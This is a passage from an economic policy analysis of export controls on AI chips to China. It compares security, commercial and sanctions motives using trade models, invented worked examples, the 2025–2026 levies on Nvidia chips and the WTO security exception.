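Tripling the weight on the military effect raises the tax more than fivefold, because the value of that effect triples while the loss from higher laptop prices stays the same. At a weight of 0.5, the two are equal and the security tax is zero. Below that, the security part is negative because the government values cheap electronics more than a weaker Chinese army.

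Trade policy can also deter. In another version of the model, governments set trade taxes before defence budgets, so each knows that its taxes will affect how much the other spends on arms. Alekseev and Lin multiply the security weight by a "conflict elasticity", which measures how strongly foreign military spending responds to relative military prices. When this elasticity is above 1, export taxes should be higher than in the basic model, and subsidies to home arms production become worthwhile.

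### When a ban is the best available choice

None of the taxes in the table comes near a ban. The tax becomes unlimited only when the numerator of the formula is as large as the elasticity. With a weight of 3, an elasticity of 2 and 10 cents returning in imports, 70 cents of every dollar would have to reach the foreign army, which is likely to be true of few dual-use goods.

Alekseev and Lin explain why governments still ban exports. A government that can only allow or forbid a sale will forbid it once the ideal tax is high enough. The United States comes close to this position, since it is not allowed to tax exports and BIS must either grant or refuse each licence.

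In the hypothetical chip market from earlier, foreigners buy 50,000 chips when there is no tax, and a tax of \$12,500 ends all sales. If each chip sold does a fixed amount of harm to security, and the government counts everyone's gains from the trade, including the buyers', the ideal tax equals the harm per chip.

| Harm per chip | Net benefit with free sale | Net benefit with a ban | Net benefit with the ideal tax |
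|---|---|---|---|
| \$5,000 | \$62.5 million | 0 | \$112.5 million |
| \$8,000 | −\$87.5 million | 0 | \$40.5 million |

A government that cannot use a tax should allow the trade when the harm is \$5,000 per chip and ban it when the harm is \$8,000. The ban becomes the better choice above \$6,250, half of the tax that would end all sales. Even at \$8,000, a ban is only second-best because it also stops 18,000 sales to buyers who value the chips enough to cover the harm.

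The case for a ban depends on whose gains the government counts. If it cared only about Americans and chip companies made no profit, any harm would make a ban better than free sale. But Nvidia's profits are large, so an American government has something to lose from a ban even if it ignores Chinese buyers.

A government with more precise export controls has less reason to ban sales. The January 2026 terms for the H200, which included a 25 per cent levy and a quantity limit, seem closer to the ideal tax than the earlier presumption of denial was. The change could therefore mean that Washington had found a better way to control exports, not that it feared the Chinese army less.

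### Do governments restrict the goods the model picks out?

To test the model, Alekseev and Lin needed a military score for every traded product. They could not use actual American sales to China, because existing rules already distort them. For example, nuclear warheads would score zero because the United States sells none to China. They used sales within the United States instead, where companies trade much more freely. They combined the 2018 US input–output table, which records what each industry buys from the others, with Pentagon contracts to calculate the share of each industry's sales that ends up with the American military. They then divided that share by the product's import demand elasticity to get a score from 0 to 1, which they call military use.

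Aluminium powders (0.66), warships (0.58) and tanks (0.56) have the highest scores. If the security weight is 1, a score of 0.66 implies an export tax of nearly 200 per cent. Cruise ships and ferries come next at 0.40, probably because the data group them with other shipbuilding, and the navy is a large customer of that industry.

Alekseev and Lin compared the scores with the European Union's 2018 list of dual-use goods. The chance that a product is on the list rises from 5 per cent at the bottom of the ranking to 50 per cent at the top. For American export restrictions announced after 2022, it rises from 9 to 50 per cent. They also fitted a curve to the share of products listed at each point in the ranking and calculated the R-squared, the proportion of the variation the curve accounts for.

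| Product ranking | R-squared, EU dual-use list | R-squared, US restrictions after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales made directly to the military | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Military centrality | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Military use (centrality divided by elasticity) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Each refinement from the theory improves the fit, which is good evidence that regulators consider indirect sales and substitutes. But the R-squared of 0.85 describes averages over many products. For individual products, military use alone accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in whether a product is on the EU list, and the direct military share for about 2 per cent. The score therefore ranks groups of products well but is a poor predictor of whether a particular product faces controls.

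The EU list has also grown. It covered about 600 product codes in the late 2000s and about 1,200 in 2023, out of some 5,200, and the share of world trade under the listed codes rose from 25 to 45 per cent. Exporters of items under a listed code must check whether they need a permit, and often they do not. The jumps came in 2015 and 2022, after Russia's two attacks on Ukraine. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, documents that the share of American exports subject to controls also doubled between 2010 and 2024.

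The theory implies that as tension rises, governments should move down the ranking and also restrict goods with less military use. The EU did so in 2022, when it added items such as air-conditioners and refrigerators, and the average percentile of listed goods fell from 66.3 to 63.1. After the 2014 attack, though, the average rose slightly, from 65.9 to 66.9. Lists of foreign companies fit the theory better. Companies on BIS's Military End-User List, which targets the narrowest group, come from industries that average about the 77th percentile of military centrality, compared with the 62nd for the much broader Entity List. In countries where BIS has restricted a larger share of companies, the average is lower.

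New export restrictions worldwide, by contrast, shifted toward military goods. The most military goods attracted half as many new restrictions as the least military ones in 2018 and 2019, but twice as many in 2022 and 2023. So governments were adding refrigerators to lists while concentrating new restrictions on military goods. Rising tension could explain both, if it pushes governments to tighten the rules on obviously military goods and also to widen the lists at the margin. A longer list alone is therefore weak evidence of what officials fear.

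### What winning is worth

The model does not specify how much a government values security, so Alekseev and Lin estimate this from defence spending. They assume that the United States set its 2018 defence budget so that the last dollar spent on the military was worth as much as a dollar left with households. They then calculate how valuable victory over China must be to justify that budget. This value, which they call the conflict prize, is about 2.5 times annual American GDP, so raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth about 2.5 per cent of a year's GDP.

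In their calibration, the two sides are almost evenly matched. They estimate from decades of Western and Eastern military budgets that military strength has diminishing returns, such that a 1 per cent increase in American military strength raises the chance of winning by about 0.125 percentage points. If American and allied forces are worth 22.7 per cent of GDP, that increase costs 0.227 per cent of GDP. Before prices and wages adjust, each percentage point of probability therefore costs about 1.8 per cent of GDP (0.227 divided by 0.125), which implies a prize of 1.8 times GDP. Including the effects of military spending on wages and prices raises the prize to 2.5 times GDP.

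| What counts as military strength | Its value (% of US GDP) | Prize before wages and prices adjust | Prize after they adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's US budget | 3.3 | 27% | 36% |
| Adding US stockpiles | 16.4 | 132% | 179% |
| Adding allies' budgets | 18.0 | 145% | 197% |
| Adding allies' stockpiles | 22.7 | 183% | 249% |

The estimate ranges from about a third of annual GDP to two and a half times GDP, depending mostly on how one counts old ships and aircraft. Alekseev and Lin chose the highest figure as their baseline because the world has become more dangerous since 2018 and nobody outside government knows the size of secret budgets. The method also assumes the 2018 budget was the right one, so if lobbying or habit inflated that budget, the estimate is too high.

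Even with the largest prize, the best unilateral American export taxes, used alone, raise the ratio of American to Chinese military equipment by only 1.7 per cent, though this figure changes considerably when allies join in or goods pass through third countries. If Beijing can respond by taxing its households more to fund the army, the gain shrinks to about 0.3 per cent. Subsidies for the domestic defence industry raise the ratio by 11 per cent, so export controls look like a minor tool in a contest of this kind.

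### How soon a sale can reach the battlefield

Military centrality measures how much of a good reaches the foreign army but not when. The political scientist Mariya Grinberg makes timing the main factor in her theory of why countries at war keep trading with each other. Britain and Germany, for example, traded for most of the First World War, and Britain did not end all legal trade with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

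Grinberg (2026), in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, argues that governments compare how long the enemy needs to turn the gains from a purchase into battlefield strength, called the conversion time, with how long they expect the war to last. If the conversion time is longer, the sale is safe because the war will be over before the gains matter. Weapons, food and medical supplies help an army as soon as they arrive, but semiprecious jewels have to circulate through the enemy's economy for a long time before they help it fight. A government may also continue a trade that helps the enemy if ending it would damage the government's own long-term security.

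Suppose imported steel takes a year to become shells at the front. A government that expects a six-month war can keep selling steel to its enemy, but should stop once it expects the war to last two years. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first allowed exports of cotton, jute and steel to Germany. By Grinberg's count, it began the war with restrictions on only 20 per cent of the products it eventually banned, and about half were still legal to export a year later. She finds that domestic political pressure played only a marginal role in these decisions.

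Grinberg's theory and the model of military centrality can imply different controls on the same good. A steel mill that sells most of its output to the enemy's shipyards has high military centrality, but if a warship takes three years to build and the war is expected to last one, the sale would be allowed under Grinberg's theory. Under both, controls extend to goods with less military use as fear grows, whether through a longer expected war or a heavier weight on security.

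### Present use, feared use and AI chips

Military centrality depends on current sales, and AI chips are a hard case for it. Outsiders do not know how many of China's AI chips serve its armed forces, but most buyers are internet and cloud companies, so the direct military share may well be small. Suppose it is 2 cents in the dollar, and 1 cent returns to the United States because most of the chips stay in Chinese data centres. With a weight of 3 and an elasticity of 2, the security tax is 2.6 per cent, or \$641 on a \$25,000 chip, which is a far weaker control than a presumption of denial.

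Expected future use raises the figure. If officials see a one in four chance that the army will take over most of the country's computing power while the chips still work, raising its share to 70 cents, the expected share is 19 cents. The tax is then about 39 per cent, and a ban could be the best choice for a government that cannot tax. The weight should be higher too, because military strength is worth more in a war than in peacetime, which Alekseev and Lin list among their model's omissions. But nobody can observe the probability of such a takeover. If the theory allows whatever future officials have in mind, it can be used to justify almost any control and predicts very little.

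Such fears can also extend only so far ahead, since a chip bought in 2022 will be slow by 2030. Its longer-lasting military value lies in the AI models that people train with it. A civilian company might train a model on chips bought without any military contract, and the army could then copy it at almost no cost and use it everywhere. The harm would be considerable even though the army's share of chip sales would be close to zero. This is the best security argument for controlling chips used by ordinary Chinese companies, and a stronger one than the present military share. It also fits BIS's complaint that China merges civilian and military technology. Alekseev and Lin acknowledge this gap in their analysis when they name the spread of critical technology as a subject for further work. They also suggest that Nvidia's AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation but not for the physical production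 of weapons.

The military-use scores fit official lists well, but they rest on industry data, so they cannot distinguish an H100 from a chip in a washing machine or explain why BIS set its threshold for AI chips at a TPP of 4,800. Within the European Commission's list of critical battlefield goods, semiconductors score at the 74th percentile, well below radio-electronics at the 95th, although the Commission gives semiconductors higher priority.

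Security fears can also explain only part of the events of 2026. If the US government had put less weight on the Chinese military threat, that would explain why it allowed H200 sales in January, but not why it tightened the rules on rented computing power in November. The conditions on H200 licences partly explain the difference, because they give BIS some control over who uses the chips. BIS has much less control when a Chinese company rents the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. A government whose fears had not changed could therefore reasonably prefer direct sales, which it can monitor, to rentals. But this does not explain why BIS banned direct sales before 2026, since it could have set the same conditions in 2022.

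Grinberg's theory has to be stretched to cover chips, because she wrote about countries already at war and assumes that governments at peace can weigh many other concerns. For a government preparing for war, the relevant horizon is the time until the war begins plus the time it will last. If American officials think a war over Taiwan could come within ten years, a chip that takes three years to affect a weapon is dangerous, and so is a machine that takes six years to produce such chips. BIS restricted chips and chipmaking machines on the same day in October 2022, which fits a long horizon. Britain, which had a short horizon in 1914, began with the goods that would matter soonest.

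The H20 fits less well with the idea that BIS restricts chips according to how quickly they could be put to military use. Its fast memory suits it to running finished models, which an army could use for targeting or planning at once. Training a new model and building it into weapons takes longer. If speed of military use had guided BIS, it would have restricted chips like the H20 first. Instead, it restricted powerful training chips in 2022 and did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025. BIS may have failed to foresee how much fast memory would matter. If it did foresee this, the order suggests that officials cared more about China's ability to develop advanced AI than about how soon any particular chip could help its military.

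## How a security control differs from a trade barrier

Keeping China behind in AI would reduce a military danger to the United States and also leave American AI companies with a weaker competitor. A government could restrict chip exports for either reason and justify it in the same words. One way to separate the motives is to work out how a government that cared only about money would handle chip exports, then compare that with what Washington has done.

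### The export tax that makes the most money

Suppose many American companies can each make a chip for \$20,000. Competition keeps the price at \$20,000, so none of them makes a profit. Foreign buyers have a constant import demand elasticity of *e*, so a 1 per cent price rise cuts their purchases by about *e* per cent. If the government taxes each chip, the foreign price rises by the full tax, and the country's gain is the tax times the number of chips sold:

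$$G = (p-c)\,A\,p^{-e}$$

Here *c* is the cost of a chip, *p* is the foreign price including the tax, and *A* reflects the size of the market. When the price rises by 1 per cent, the country earns an extra 1 per cent of *p* on each chip it still sells, but it loses the tax, *p* − *c*, on *e* per cent of its sales. At the best price the two are equal, so *p* = *e*(*p* − *c*), and the best tax is:

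$$p-c=\frac{c}{e-1}$$

With an elasticity of 3, the best tax is half the cost, or \$10,000 per chip. The table assumes that foreigners would buy 100,000 chips if the price were \$20,000. (These figures, like the others in the worked examples below, are invented.)

| Tax per chip | Foreign price | Chips sold | American gain | Foreign buyers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$20,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
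| \$5,000 | \$25,000 | 51,200 | \$256 million | \$360 million |
| \$10,000 | \$30,000 | 29,630 | \$296 million | \$556 million |
| \$20,000 | \$40,000 | 12,500 | \$250 million | \$750 million |
| Ban | none | 0 | 0 | \$1,000 million |

An export tax on chips improves the American terms of trade, since foreigners pay more for each chip while the prices Americans pay for their imports stay the same. Foreign buyers lose more than Americans gain, but a government that cares only about its own country ignores their loss. It would still never choose a ban, which earns nothing. The best tax rate for such a government depends only on the buyer's lack of substitutes, not on the buyer's military strength.

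### What changes when one company dominates

The argument for the tax assumes that competing companies charge too little from the country's point of view. Nvidia has few close competitors, so it can raise the price by itself. A monopolist facing the same buyers would also charge \$30,000, because its profit, (*p* − *c*) times sales, is what the government wanted to maximise. The same \$296 million would go to the company's shareholders, some of them foreign, instead of to the government.

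A tax on top of that makes the country poorer. If the government charges the monopolist \$5,000 a chip, the company's cost rises to \$25,000 and it raises its price to one and a half times that, or \$37,500. Sales fall from 29,630 chips to 15,170. The Treasury collects \$76 million and the company keeps \$190 million, a total of \$266 million.

Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 per cent for its 2025 fiscal year, so its price was roughly four times its production cost. If it sets prices like the monopolist in the example, that margin implies an elasticity of about 1.3. The real markup is smaller, because gross margin leaves out research spending, but a company with such margins can exploit foreign buyers without the government's help. A ban on exports of Nvidia's best chips would give up all of the profit from those sales, so a government that imposes one either wants something other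 than money or expects to earn the money somewhere else.

### Rival sellers abroad

When a foreign company sells a competing chip, trade policy can move profit from one company to the other. James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in 1985 that this could justify an export subsidy. They assumed that each company chooses how many units to make based on what it expects the other to make, and that both sell in a third country.

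Suppose an American and a Chinese company make identical chips at a cost of \$20,000 per chip. The price of a chip is \$80,000 minus \$1 for every chip the two companies sell in total.

| American policy | American chips | Chinese chips | Price | American gain after subsidy | Chinese profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 | \$40,000 | \$400 million | \$400 million |
| Subsidy of \$15,000 per chip | 30,000 | 15,000 | \$35,000 | \$450 million | \$225 million |
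| Ban on exports | 0 | 30,000 | \$50,000 | 0 | \$900 million |

The subsidy works because it convinces the Chinese company that the American one will make more chips, so the Chinese company cuts back. A ban has the opposite effect and more than doubles the Chinese company's profit.

Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed a year later that the advice reverses if companies compete by setting prices. Suppose the two chips are similar but not identical, and each company's sales, in thousands of chips, equal 16 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its competitor's price, with prices in thousands of dollars. Without a tax, both charge \$30,000 and sell 10,000 chips. An American tax of \$4,200 per chip raises the American price to \$32,500. The Chinese company then raises its own price to \$31,000, so American sales fall only to 8,300 chips. American profit plus tax revenue rises from \$100 million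 to \$103.75 million, and Chinese profit rises from \$100 million to \$121 million.

Officials could not choose between a tax and a subsidy without knowing how the companies compete, which is hard to observe. Neither model supports stopping exports. Both predict that an American restriction helps a foreign competitor such as Huawei, an outcome that a government protecting its chip industry should want to avoid.

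### Punishment and profit pick the same goods

A government may also want to harm another country's economy and accept economic losses to do so. Becko (2024), in *A theory of economic sanctions as terms-of-trade manipulation*, asks how to do the most damage at the least cost. In his model, a trade tax hurts the foreign country by worsening its terms of trade, and the sanctioning country gains whatever foreigners lose on the trade that remains. Sanctions therefore work through the same price changes as taxes set for economic gain. The best sanction is the tax the country would set for its own gain, multiplied by a number that grows with its wish to do harm.

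For an export with a constant elasticity, the result is:

Tax (as a share of the foreign price) = (1 − λ) ÷ *e*

λ is the value the government puts on a dollar of foreign welfare. A government that cares only about its own citizens has a λ of zero, which gives the earlier tax, a third of the price when *e* is 3. A government that would pay 50 cents to cost the foreigner a dollar has a λ of −0.5.

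| What the government would pay to cost foreigners \$1 | Tax as a share of the price | Tax on a \$20,000 chip | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One third | \$10,000 | 29,630 |
| 50 cents | One half | \$20,000 | 12,500 |
| \$1 | Two thirds | \$40,000 | 3,704 |
| \$2 or more | All of it | Embargo | 0 |

As hostility grows, the government embargoes one export after another, beginning with those that foreigners find hardest to replace. It would embargo a good with an elasticity of 6 only when it was willing to pay \$5 per dollar of damage. In the 2022 version of the paper, circulated under the name John Sturm, Becko explains that imports differ because a foreign seller can lose at most the price it receives, whereas a buyer may value a good at far more than it pays. With constant elasticities, an import embargo is therefore worthwhile only if the sanctioning country ends all trade.

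It is hard to infer a government's motive from which goods it restricts, because a government seeking money and one seeking to harm a rival would restrict the same goods. American rules target chips for which Chinese buyers have poor substitutes, but this is weak evidence of either motive. The severity of the restriction is better evidence. A presumption of denial restricts exports far more than the tax that would make the most money, so if Washington was weighing costs and benefits at all, it was willing to accept economic losses to hold China back.

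The government in Becko's model wants to damage the whole foreign economy, but one that fears a foreign army would also consider military centrality, the share of sales that reaches the armed forces. The model also leaves out foreign retaliation and assumes competitive markets, though the chip market is not competitive. When one seller dominates, even small sanctions would cost the sanctioning country money instead of earning it some.

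### When technological leadership has value

*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (Lam and Santacreu, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, models companies that license technology across borders for royalties. Political tension makes the foreign user more likely to break the contract. Companies raise their royalties to cover part of this risk, but foreigners adopt less of the technology. In the data behind the model, royalty payments fall more sharply than trade in goods as countries grow politically distant, especially where the law protects patents and copyrights poorly.

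In the October 2025 version of Lam and Santacreu's *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a permanent rise in tension between the United States and China leaves Americans slightly better off, but a government that cares only about its citizens' consumption still has no reason to impose export controls. If the government also values national security, measured as relative technological leadership, controls can be worth their cost. If tighter controls also make Chinese retaliation more likely, the best policy lies between free trade and a full ban.

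This result bears on the commercial motive because the model already counts Americans' income from selling technology as consumption. Controls are therefore worthwhile only if leadership has value beyond the money it brings in. But the model does not specify why a government values leadership. Officials might want it because it helps win wars, or because they like being ahead.

The study is also still being revised. The February 2026 version still finds that controls need a motive beyond consumption, but emphasises that political division slows growth. The abstract of the July 2026 version covers licensing and incentives to innovate, and no longer mentions export controls. It would therefore be unwise to rely on exactly where the study places the best policy between free trade and a ban.

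### Signs of motive in the chip rules

A commercial policy and a security policy should differ in which countries they restrict. In the 1970s and 1980s, American chipmakers worried most about Japan, a military ally. According to the IMF's *Intersecting Paths* (2023), Washington responded by restricting imports and promoting exports, which is nearly the reverse of an export control. Today a French AI company that competes directly with OpenAI can buy H100s without a licence. Somalia and Haiti, which threaten no American company's market, are in Country Group D:5 because they are under arms embargoes. China is both a military and a commercial rival, so its treatment alone doesn't show which kind of policy this is, but the treatment of the other countries fits a security policy much better.

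The steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018 fail this test. The Trump administration justified them on national security grounds, but most of the imports came from Canada, European members of NATO, Japan and South Korea (Bown 2020, *Export Controls*).

Thresholds based on capability are a second sign that the controls serve security rather than trade protection. Jake Sullivan described the Biden policy as a "high fence around a small yard", which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance while other trade with China continues. A government exploiting Nvidia's market power would also have taxed gaming cards, where Nvidia is dominant too, but BIS exempted most of them. The 2026 remote-access rule likewise does not cover commercial recommender systems, which earn money for Chinese companies that compete with Meta and Google for advertising.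 A government protecting its own technology companies would probably have included those systems.

The January 2026 conditions for selling the H200 to China have more mixed purposes. One requires proof that the sales won't delay orders from American buyers. That has little to do with the Chinese army and resembles the limits governments place on exports of grain or medicine during a shortage. Another caps China's purchases relative to American ones, which protects an American lead whether it is military or commercial.

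Export controls that serve security can be expected to cost the exporting country's companies money, and these do. Nvidia reported in May 2025 that the new H20 licence requirement had stopped \$2.5 billion of sales in one quarter and would cost it about \$8 billion in the next. The IMF adds that lower exports of advanced products slow profit growth and leave companies with less to spend on research. These losses suggest that Washington did not impose the controls to enrich the American chip industry.

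Companies usually welcome trade barriers that protect them, but chip companies have mostly fought the export controls. In February 2020, after reports that the government might restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and jet engines, President Trump complained on Twitter about the "always used National Security excuse". According to Bown, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chip companies, applauded him. The sellers' opposition shows that the controls do not serve them, but it does not show whether the controls serve other companies.

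### The case that the controls protect a commercial lead

A ban on chip sales can make commercial sense if the United States earns more from the use of chips than from selling them. Suppose a ban costs Nvidia the \$296 million from the earlier example, but Chinese AI companies fall behind and American ones gain \$400 million of profit from customers around the world, leaving the country \$104 million ahead. Economists call this raising a rival's costs. Lost chip revenue and Nvidia's opposition are therefore not evidence against a commercial motive.

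Defenders of the controls sometimes make a similar argument themselves. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the side in favour concedes that controls reduce American companies' sales. But it argues that what matters is those companies' position relative to foreign competitors, because without controls China could catch up, develop substitutes and then displace American products at home and abroad. This argument concerns market share as well as security.

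American law also makes the two hard to separate. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the act limits controls to genuine security concerns, but if leadership is itself a security concern, the limit excludes very little. The Trump administration's 2017 security strategy went further and declared that economic security is national security.

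Bown accepts that an export control can be the best policy when a foreign buyer is a real threat, because it addresses the danger more directly than a tariff or a subsidy would. But a government can also use export controls to take income from other countries, including allies, while claiming to act for security. Bown worries that if governments suspect each other of this, they will stop cooperating on the controls that security does require. He also points to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which in April 2018 lost access to American components for breaking a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump overruled the Commerce Department and brought the penalty into his trade talks with China.

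The restrictions on Huawei are also hard to classify. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) traces how their justification shifted from sales to Iran to the fear that Chinese intelligence could hide back doors in the world's phone networks. The later justification still concerned security, but the main effect was commercial, because the controls severely restricted Huawei's telecoms business worldwide.

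The commercial reading fits AI chip controls poorly in two ways. If the controls were meant to protect a commercial advantage, they would restrict every serious competitor in AI, but companies in allied countries can buy what they like. The most protectionist government would also impose the strictest controls, yet Lawfare notes the paradox that the Trump White House, the most hawkish on trade in generations, is far more open than Biden's was to selling leading AI chips to China. The commercial advantage in AI was presumably worth at least as much in 2026 as in 2022. Protecting it was probably a welcome side effect for many officials and a reason in its own right for some, but it does a poor job of explaining which buyers and uses the rules cover.

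### The 15 and 25 per cent levies

In August 2025 the government also began asking Nvidia and AMD for 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China, in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. No statute or regulation set out the charge. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials had said they expected to receive 15 per cent or more but had published no rule requiring it.

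The government had a good reason not to put in writing its deal with Nvidia and AMD, which agreed to pay it a fixed share of their revenue from chip exports. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for services they use, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the use of the port. A fixed share of revenue has the same problem because it depends on the value of sales. The 2018 export control act also forbids fees for processing licence applications. Calling the payment voluntary might avoid both problems, but a payment that a company must make in order to sell is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. Nvidia and AMD were the companies best placed to sue, but they had agreed to the terms.

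The 25 per cent levy on the H200 has a firmer legal basis. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed it as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the law behind the 2018 steel tariffs. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so if they pass through the United States on their way to China, the government can tax them on arrival. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and many other domestic uses, so it falls mainly on chips that will leave again. Companies can often reclaim American duties on goods they re-export, and the levy would raise little if they could do so here.

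The levy helps to explain why BIS reviews an H200 more favourably if it ships to China from the United States than from elsewhere. The chip is equally dangerous in China either way. Shipping it from the United States has a security benefit, because an American laboratory can test it, but this route also takes the chip through American customs, where the levy is collected.

It is uncertain whether the courts would accept this arrangement. They allow general taxes on goods that are later exported, but a duty that exempts chips staying in the country looks much like a tax on exports. Section 232 also requires a finding that the imports threaten national security. Legally, then, the threat comes from importing H200s from Taiwan, while exporting them to China requires only a licence.

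As economics, both levies are taxes on a seller that already charges a high price. The table applies them to the earlier monopolist, treating each as a share of the sale price. (The tariff's true base is the value declared at import, which may be lower.)

| Policy | Price | Chips sold | To the government | To the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | \$30,000 | 29,630 | 0 | \$296 million | \$296 million |
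| 15 per cent levy | \$35,294 | 18,196 | \$96 million | \$182 million | \$278 million |
| 25 per cent levy | \$40,000 | 12,500 | \$125 million | \$125 million | \$250 million |
| Ban | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government without security concerns would not choose either levy to enrich the country, because the country earns more by selling freely. It might still choose one to shift money from Nvidia to the Treasury.

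If the levy is instead a charge for danger, we can infer from its size how much harm the government expects from each chip. A 25 per cent levy leaves the company three quarters of each sale, which raises its effective cost per chip from \$20,000 to \$26,667. The country does best when the levy raises the company's cost by exactly the harm each chip does, so 25 per cent is right if that harm is \$6,667. A government choosing between free sale and a ban should ban only if the harm exceeds the profit it gives up, which is \$10,000 per chip. By this reckoning, a government that moved from a ban to the levy either lowered its estimate of the harm by at least a third or believed that the new licence conditions had reduced the harm by that much.

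The gap is far wider at Nvidia's reported margins. The profit on a chip is about three times its cost, while the harm implied by the levy is a third of its cost, a ninefold difference. For the same estimate of the danger to justify both policies, laboratory tests and customer checks would have to remove nearly nine tenths of it. They are unlikely to have removed that much, so a lower estimate of the danger or a new interest in the revenue probably contributed to the change.

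The levy is also the same whether the buyer is a weapons laboratory or an online shop. Any screening of buyers happens in the licence review, and the levy only raises the price. The government also has a reason to approve sales to China, because its income from the levy grows with them.

### China's complaint and the security exception

On 12 December 2022 China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to cover ordinary protectionism. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids members to restrict exports through quotas or licences. Article I requires them to treat all other members alike. A licence requirement for exports to Shanghai but not to London appears to break both.

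Article XI of the GATT generally forbids export licensing but makes an exception for export taxes. Washington could therefore defend an open 25 per cent export tax on H200s more easily under Article XI than a presumption of denial. The tax would still discriminate against China, however, and the US Constitution forbids export taxes, though it allows export licensing.

The American defence is Article XXI, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Two of these could apply to chips:

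- The trade supplies a foreign or domestic armed force. The text covers goods sold "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", which is close to the idea behind military centrality.
- The member acts in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

The United States maintains that each member judges for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies, so WTO judges have nothing to decide. WTO panels have rejected this view. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, the panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. It left Russia wide discretion over the response but required good faith, so a member may not simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The panel set a low bar, requiring that the measure be a plausible way to protect the interest the member names.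 Economists also ask whether chip controls are trade measures relabeled as security measures.

Three days before China filed its complaint, another panel rejected the American security defence of the steel and aluminium tariffs, finding that a worldwide glut of steel was not a grave enough emergency. Later that month a panel rejected the American security defence in a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, despite serious political tension. Washington might therefore struggle to show that an emergency with China existed in 2022. The military-supply clause looks more promising, but the United States would have to connect chips bought by ordinary internet companies to the Chinese army, probably by citing China's policy of merging civilian and military technology.

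China had not asked for a WTO panel on the chip controls by the end of 2025, though a complainant may do so once 60 days of consultations have failed. A victory would have had little effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so appealing a ruling leaves it without legal force. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings.

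China may also have reasons not to want a narrow reading of Article XXI. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it too cited national security. *How export restrictions threaten economic security* (Bown, 2025) argues that fear of such restrictions has driven governments to adopt tariffs and industrial subsidies, and that countries hoping to cooperate will have to accept new limits on restricting exports to each other.

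## Whether stronger states restrict rivals more

A country can withhold only what its rival lacks, so export controls always come from a state that is ahead in something. Whether we should expect stronger states to restrict their rivals more depends on what "stronger" means.

| Meaning of strength | Example | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A technological lead | American chip designers compared with Chinese ones | Controls depend on how far behind the rival is |
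| Control of a hard-to-replace input | China's refining of rare earths, the metals in strong magnets | Even a weaker state restricts a stronger one, in goods with poor substitutes |
| Overall power, meaning the size of the economy and the armed forces | The United States compared with Japan in the 1980s | Controls depend on whether the rival is gaining ground |

The United States has all of these advantages over China in AI chips, so the chip rules alone cannot show which one matters.

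### A leader, a laggard and the choice to share

Camacho, a consultant, and three economists worked out when a technological lead gives a country a reason to hold back. The December 2025 version of their paper, Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues' *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (2025), describes a leader and a laggard with the same amount of labour. The leader produces more with it. Its technology is dual-use in a strong sense, since it is equally good for making consumer goods and arms. Events then run in this order:

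1. The leader announces whether it will share its technology, and the laggard announces whether it will accept. The transfer happens only if both agree.
2. Each country divides its labour between consumer goods and arms, without seeing the other's choice.
3. With probability σ there is peace. Each country consumes its own goods, and the arms turn out to be useless. Otherwise the two countries fight over all the consumer goods that both have made, and each takes a share equal to its share of the arms.

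If *X* is a country's output of consumer goods and *G* its output of arms, country *i* can expect to consume:

$$U_i=(1-\sigma)\,\frac{G_i}{G_1+G_2}\,(X_1+X_2)+\sigma X_i$$

If peace were certain, neither country would arm, and the leader would not mind sharing technology. When conflict is possible, sharing affects the leader in two opposite ways. A more productive laggard can make more consumer goods, so there is more to win. It can also make more arms, so the leader has to arm more heavily and may still end up with a smaller share of the goods.

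Suppose conflict is certain and the leader's technology is 1, so it can make 1 unit of output, while a laggard with technology 0.05 can make 0.05 units. The laggard puts all of its labour into arms, because its own goods would be worth little next to a share of the leader's. The leader does best by making √(0.05 × 1.05) − 0.05 = 0.18 units of arms. It then has 0.82 units of goods and keeps 78 per cent of them, or 0.64 units.

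| Laggard's technology | Laggard's arms | Leader's arms | Goods at stake | Leader's share | Leader gets | Laggard gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 78% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 (full transfer) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

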